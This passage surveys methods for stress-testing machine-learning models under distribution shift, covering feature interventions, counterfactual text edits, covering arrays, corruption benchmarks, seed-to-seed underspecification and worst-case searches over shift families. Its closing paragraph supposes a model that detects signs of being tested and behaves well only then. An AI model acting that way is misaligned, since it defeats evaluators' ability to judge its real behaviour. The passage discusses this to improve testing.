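Cheng and Li divide a network's features into segments and intervene on each one. They replace a segment with values from other images to see whether correct predictions become wrong, then keep that segment and replace all the others to see whether correct predictions stay correct. They retrain a classifier on the few segments that do best on both tests in every training domain. On handwritten digits altered in four ways not seen in training, this classifier averaged 87.4% accuracy, versus 73.0% for the best of the other methods and 57.9% for ordinary training. On the image collection PACS,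 it averaged 91.4%, versus 83.5% for ordinary training, and had the highest accuracy in five of the six comparisons.

These interventions show which features the classifier uses, but they don't show whether those features are connected to the label in the world. If every training image of a horse had the same watermark and no other image did, a segment that encoded the watermark could pass both tests. Cheng and Li's theorem rules this out by assuming that the relation between spurious features and the label varies between domains.

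### Training on edited text

If a stress test reveals a weakness, an obvious remedy is to train on edited examples. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) tried this by paying people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa, with as few changes as possible. The edits don't change a film's genre, so the word "horror" appears equally often with both labels across the original and edited reviews, and no longer predicts a negative review.

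Training on 1,700 film reviews and their edited versions gave higher accuracy than training on 3,400 unedited reviews in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of model tested on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and Twitter posts. With the edited data, BERT's accuracy on Amazon reviews, for example, rose from 80.0% to 85.1%, while its accuracy on the original film reviews fell slightly, from 90.2% to 88.5%.

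In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) offer an explanation based on measurement error. Suppose a hidden variable affects both a relevant and an irrelevant feature, and only the relevant one affects the label. If all the variables have unit noise and we measure the features perfectly, least squares gives the relevant feature a weight of 1 and the irrelevant one a weight of 0. If we measure the relevant feature with an error of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because the irrelevant feature now adds information about the hidden variable. Edits that change the relevant feature on its own break the correlation between the features and return the second weight to 0. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect features act like measurement error.

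The idea was tested by replacing words with noise. When noise replaced the words that editors had left alone, a simple classifier lost 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp. When noise replaced the words that editors had changed, the classifier lost 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp.

The benefit did not carry over to natural language inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 sentence pairs that included Kaushik and colleagues' edits. The model did no better on MNLI than one trained on 8,300 unedited pairs. On a test that adds "and false is not true" to sentences without changing the answer, it did worse than a model trained on only the 1,700 original pairs that the edits were based on. The edited set was also less varied, with about 70%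 as many distinct four-word sequences as the unedited set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to incomplete edits. If editors always change the verb to reverse an answer, other words that matter, such as numbers, stay the same while the label changes. The model then learns to ignore those words as if they were spurious. In Joshi and He's linear model, if the edited features carry a quarter of the reliable signal and a shift makes the spurious features uninformative, the mean squared difference from the ideal robust predictor's output is 0.30 when training includes the edits and 0.17 when it doesn't.

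RoBERTa showed the same effect. After training on edits that only insert words, it scored 79.3% on test edits of that kind but 67.8% on edits that replace words. Training on the same number of unedited pairs gave 74.9% and 75.2%, respectively. A good score on one kind of edit can therefore come with a loss on another. With the total number of examples fixed, training on more kinds of edits improved accuracy on MNLI.

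Better pretraining seems to reduce the benefit. Training on the full set of edits changed BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2%, but RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits also strengthened an existing spurious correlation, because people often created contradictions by adding negation words. On MNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% with the edits and 63.3% without.

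Sentiment may be the easier case because words such as "excellent" and "awful" mean much the same in reviews of films and of shoes, whereas one sentence can contradict another in many unrelated ways. In a later paper, *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also found smaller gains from the edits than expected, but they report improvements on both tasks after adding two constraints to training.

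*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) instead uses edits to identify which correlations a model relies on before trying to remove them. A language model proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and a statistical test keeps those associated with a label. Another language model then edits the pattern out of each example while preserving the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, it was using the pattern. The edits confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, although both were trained on the same data.

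Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer of each classifier on data in which the confirmed patterns no longer predicted the label. Accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test set in which relying on words shared by the two sentences gives wrong answers. In sentiment analysis, the edits showed that the classifier used none of the proposed patterns, and retraining to remove them did not help. HANS targets one of the weaknesses the edits confirmed, so the gain is evidence that the retraining worked, and weaker evidence that accuracy would rise in an arbitrary new domain.

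## What a finite set of interventions leaves untested

Suppose a tester can vary ten factors, such as lighting and blur, at five levels each. That allows 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes only 41 tests, one under normal conditions and four for each factor. What the tester can infer from them about the other combinations depends on how the factors interact.

### From single factors to combinations

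If losses add up, the 41 results determine the loss from every combination of the tested corruptions. For example, if blur lowers accuracy by 10 points and noise lowers it by 15, the two together would lower it by 25. Weaker assumptions give a range. If adding a second corruption never helps, the pair lowers accuracy by at least 15 points, and if the joint loss never exceeds the sum, the pair lowers it by at most 25. Without any such assumption, the two single tests put no limit on the loss from the pair.

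We could also assume that factors interact only in pairs. Accuracy in all 9,765,625 conditions then depends on 761 numbers: one for normal conditions, 40 for single changes, and 16 for each of the 45 pairs of factors.

Software engineers use a similar assumption in combinatorial interaction testing. As *TestifAI* (2026) explains, this method builds a covering array, a small set of tests that includes every combination of values for any t factors. Here is one for three factors and t = 2:

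| Test | Dim light | Blur | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of "yes" and "no". But no test has all three problems at once, so a network that fails only on dim, blurred, rainy pictures would pass. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines t-way coverage as the proportion of valid t-factor combinations that appear in a test set. These tests cover 100% of pairs and 50% of triples. With ten factors at five levels each, covering all pairs takes at least 25 tests, and covering all triples takes at least 125.

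Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve only a few factors. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that this is true of software, but neural networks may be different. A network's accuracy often declines gradually as conditions worsen, and testers have to divide continuous factors such as brightness into levels before they can count combinations.

Evidence from neural networks suggests that interventions applied together usually reduce performance by less than the sum of their separate losses. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) corrupted several kinds of input to multimodal models at once. For each of four types of combination, the average joint loss was between 0.94 and 22.62 percentage points smaller than the sum of the single losses. None of the 29 joint conditions reduced Gemini 3 Flash's performance as much as the most damaging single corruption, which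 dropped words from the text.

Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found a similar pattern with over 100,000 models. They selected training images so that an attribute was correlated with the label, had some rare values, or lacked some values altogether. In the test images, every combination of attributes was equally common. Accuracy generally fell as they combined more of these shifts. But a spurious correlation alone lowered accuracy almost as much as one combined with other shifts, and more than the other two shifts together.

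Such averages can hide exceptions. Drenkow and colleagues also warn that results for distortions tested one at a time do not transfer easily to real conditions, where several factors interact.

The order of corruptions can matter too, since blurring a noisy picture gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trained networks on six single corruptions and tested them on 160 ordered combinations. Six corruptions allow 1,950 ordered combinations of two or more, even if each is used at most once and at a single severity. Other benchmarks leave users to create combinations. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of driving videos, has one corruption per clip and supplies scripts for adding more.

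### Whether artificial changes predict natural ones

Even testing every combination of factors would be of little use if they were the wrong factors. In 2020, Taori and colleagues examined whether robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural ones. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, including 38 types of corruption. One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used to build the ImageNet test set.

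Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. One reason may be that effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was small, since even in the best case the loss in accuracy fell only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts.

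Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor of robustness to new datasets. But models trained on those corruptions were not substantially more robust to new datasets. One early exception to the general pattern was a combination of two augmentation methods that gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects.

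Later evidence seems more favourable to artificial tests. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on 15 artificial corruptions with scores on real photographs taken at night or in rain, snow and fog. The correlation was 0.759, and they conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy. The results for individual conditions varied widely:

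| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to what it tests.

These results don't contradict Taori and colleagues, because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores. A better model usually scores higher on both artificial and real bad weather, even if it loses as much accuracy as its good-weather score would predict. Raw scores can help someone choose a model for bad weather, but they are weak evidence that making a model robust to artificial fog will help it in real fog.

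Jeon and colleagues tested four augmentation methods on networks trained from scratch. With augmentation, average accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.8% on datasets with constructed shifts but fell from 53.9% to 51.2% on three datasets with naturally occurring shifts. When the networks started from pretrained weights, augmentation raised accuracy by about 2 points on the constructed shifts and about 7 points on the natural ones.

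The strength of a change matters as well as its type. Agnihotri and colleagues used level 3 of five severity levels because earlier work had found the lowest too weak and the highest too strong. A good score at level 3 doesn't guarantee one at level 5 unless, as in Christiansen and colleagues' theorem, something limits how steeply the function can change. Learned generators can imitate changes that no formula describes, but only for attributes in their training data.

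### Equal validation accuracy, different behaviour

Even a realistic test evaluates only one trained network, and retraining may produce one that behaves differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar accuracy on held-out data from the training domain. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, then determine which one it returns.

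One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this difference. Growth of 0.2 per day is consistent with β = 0.4 and D = 5 days, but also with β = 0.25 and D = 20 days. In the first case, 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second 48%. An intervention that halves β would stop the growth in the first case but only slow it in the second.

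Here, the two versions have the same training error, unlike in the two-feature example, where ERM failed by relying on the instrument because doing so lowered the training error.

To look for underspecification in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, varying only how the final stage of training began. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest severity, and ObjectNet shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

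| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of the network that were almost equally accurate on ordinary images differed much more in accuracy on images corrupted in certain ways. The differences on ObjectNet were smaller than on those corrupted images, but still larger than chance would explain.

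Medical models showed the same problem. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test set. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 15 networks that predict kidney injury from hospital records. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell and the differences between networks grew. Two networks that differed only in their random seed mostly changed their decisions at different points in the patients' records.

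### Why another test does not single out a model

Suppose three features are identical in the training data, X₁ = X₂ = X₃, and the right predictor is X₁. Any predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ + w₃X₃ whose weights add up to 1 makes the same predictions as X₁ in training. If we change X₂ alone and the output stays the same, w₂ must be zero, but the weight could still be split between X₁ and X₃ in any way. Changing X₃ alone would determine w₃, and therefore w₁.

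The choice of intervention also matters. If the only test raises X₂ and X₃ by the same amount, a predictor with w₂ = 5 and w₃ = −5 passes because the two effects cancel, although it depends heavily on both. For a real network, nobody has a complete list of the features that the training data fail to separate, so nobody knows how many tests would be enough.

D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main MNLI test set, but their scores on stress tests varied much more. Across the models, accuracy on HANS, a stress test that targets reliance on shared words, had a rank correlation of between −0.1 and 0.2 with accuracy on each of 11 other stress tests. Choosing the model with the best HANS score would therefore give little assurance that it handles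 spelling errors well, for example.

These low correlations hold for models that were trained with the same procedure and have nearly equal ordinary accuracy. Models from different procedures can differ in general quality, and better models tend to score higher on many tests. This may be why Jeon and colleagues found that methods helping with one kind of shift tended to help with others.

If an underspecified training procedure can already return a robust predictor without losing accuracy on the ordinary test, adding a requirement that selects this predictor need not reduce that accuracy. In the kidney example, a model trained without the time of day performed as well on the ordinary test as one trained with it.

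### A recent measurement in speech recognition

Underspecification remains a problem when training starts from a capable model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of audiobook recordings to adapt a speech model whose language component has two billion parameters. They did this six times from the same starting weights, changing only the seed.

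On held-out audiobook recordings, the word error rates of the six runs were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error on audiobooks had the highest error. Three runs of a version with a larger language component differed by up to 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

A larger test set doesn't remove this uncertainty. Ginjala and colleagues increased their accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings and measured the ratio of the highest group error rate to the lowest. The sampling uncertainty in this ratio shrank ninefold, but its standard deviation between runs only fell from 1.27 to 1.22. More varied training data reduced the differences between runs more, but did not eliminate them.

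A stress-test result therefore applies to one set of trained weights, and a developer who retrains the model should test it again. Comparisons between methods need several seeds per method, or at least an allowance for variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) proposes adding a term for this variation to the statistical comparison, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model outperforms another.

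### Searching a family of shifts

The best way to address the coverage problem is to stop choosing individual test conditions by hand. In *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) define a family of plausible changes to mechanisms and search it for the one that reduces a given model's performance most. Their method needs only data from the training domain.

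In Thams and colleagues' main example, a model predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result if there is one. Doctors order tests more often for sick patients, so the order itself is informative. A new hospital may have a different testing policy, which they represent by adding a number δ to the log-odds of ordering a test and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Separate values of δ for sick and healthy patients allow more complicated policies.

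The tester then limits the size of δ and looks for

sup over ‖δ‖ ≤ λ of E_δ[ℓ],

where ℓ is the model's loss and E_δ is the average under the shifted distribution. Without the limit λ, the worst case here is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is useless as a warning.

Reweighting estimates the loss under a given δ by counting each existing case more or less heavily, according to how much more or less common it would become. With large shifts, a few cases can dominate the average. Suppose five independent problems each affect 20% of photographs, and a shift raises each share to 65%. A photograph with all five problems must then count about 360 times as much as before, but only one photograph in 3,125 has all five.

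**A local approximation.** Thams and colleagues instead approximate the loss near the training distribution by a quadratic function. For one binary factor W with direct causes Z, and a single shift δ in its log-odds, this is

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δ·G + ½δ²·H,

where

G = E[cov(ℓ, W | Z)] and H = E[cov(ℓ, (W − E[W | Z])² | Z)].

G is positive if, among cases with the same Z, the model's loss tends to be higher when W = 1. H describes how this effect changes as W becomes more common. Both are averages over the training distribution, so computing them requires no reweighting.

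For example, suppose a network misclassifies 5% of bright photographs and 25% of dim ones, and 20% of photographs are dim. Then G = 0.032 and H = 0.0192, and we can compare the approximation with the exact answer:

| δ | Share of dim photographs | Exact error | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 40% | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 65% | 18.0% | 19.2% |
| 4 | 93% | 23.6% | 37.2% |

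The approximation is excellent for the smallest shift and useless for the largest, where it exceeds the 25% error on dim photographs alone.

With several factors, the quadratic also contains a term for each pair of changes. It leaves out interactions among three or more, much like a covering array for pairs. Thams and colleagues justify the approximation by the small size of the shifts and prove a bound on its error. They can also efficiently find the largest value of the quadratic within the limit λ, whereas maximizing the reweighted loss is hard in general.

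### The test on generated faces

Thams and colleagues tried both approaches on a network that classifies gender from pictures of faces. They generated the faces from a causal model of attributes such as age, baldness and lipstick, so they could generate data under any shift and measure the true accuracy. The family of shifts had 31 parameters, each a change in the log-odds of one attribute for one combination of its causes. They set λ = 2, which allows one probability alone to move from 50% to 88%, or all 31 to move from 50% to about 59%.

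The network's original accuracy was 91.2%. The table gives averages over 100 sets of validation data.

| | Shift found by approximation | Shift found by reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy under the shift | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy estimated by the same method | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Search time | 0.01 seconds | 2.14 seconds |

The approximation found a more harmful shift than reweighting did in 96% of runs and estimated its effect more accurately. When both methods evaluated the shift found by the approximation, they did equally well, so reweighting's weakness is in the search. A search for the lowest estimated accuracy tends to select shifts whose estimates are too low by chance.

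In one typical result, the shift raised the probability of baldness from 4.7% to 10.9% among older women and lowered it from 37.8% to 21.4% among young men. Accuracy was lower under this shift than under any of 400 random shifts of the same size. A developer can see from these changes which associations the network probably relies on, which a single worst-case accuracy figure would not reveal.

### What the search still assumes

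With this search, the tester doesn't have to list conditions, but must still list the mechanisms that may change. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst case can be falsely reassuring if the list omits an important real change. The tester must also have recorded the relevant attributes and know which variables influence each listed mechanism.

More fundamentally, the method can only make existing kinds of case more or less common. If no photograph in the data shows snow, changing δ cannot add one. The method also assumes that the distribution of images for given attributes stays the same, so it could estimate the effect of using an existing scanner more often, but not of introducing a new one.

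Choosing λ also takes judgement, because the data cannot determine which limit is realistic for a future hospital. When Thams and colleagues raised λ from 2 to 8, the average drop in accuracy grew from 3.8 to 23 percentage points. The approximation also becomes less reliable as λ grows.

These assumptions are at least explicit. The search uses only each network's losses on the same data, so it takes little enough compute to repeat for every retrained network.

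### Pretraining data and signs of a test

It can be unclear whether a test domain is new to a large pretrained model. Taori and colleagues found that training on much larger datasets was the only intervention that improved robustness to several natural shifts, with gains of up to 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. A large web collection probably contains many paintings and sculptures like those in ImageNet-R, so some of this gain may come from training on similar pictures. The amount of data alone does not seem to explain the gains. When Taori and colleagues trained on random subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images per class, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not change.

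Jeon and colleagues also tested models such as CLIP and GPT-4o without further training. These models averaged 82.3% on the datasets with constructed shifts and 32.2% on the three with natural shifts. The constructed shifts were differences from training sets that these models never used, so the 82.3% is not evidence of robustness to those shifts. On Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset, several of the models did no better than guessing. Jeon and colleagues attribute such differences to what the models' training data contained, but they did not measure how much that data overlapped with the test datasets.

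The most direct test would be to remove everything that resembles the test domain from the training data, retrain, and compare the scores. This requires access to the original data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Excluding test cases from only the last stage of training isn't enough. Ginjala and colleagues, for example, kept their accent recordings out of the adaptation data, but part of their starting model had already been trained on about 90,000 hours of speech. An easier option is to invent distortions unlikely to occur in any training set, as Li, Klein and colleagues did, but users are unlikely to encounter them either.

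A model may also respond to signs that an input is a test, such as an oddly irrelevant clause or traces of an image editor. If every test input carries such a sign and no input in deployment does, the tester has never varied the sign, and the model's good behaviour may depend on it. Adding more test inputs of the same kind will not reveal this. The tester can instead present the same task with and without the sign and compare the model's behaviour, but this only works for signs the tester has thought of.
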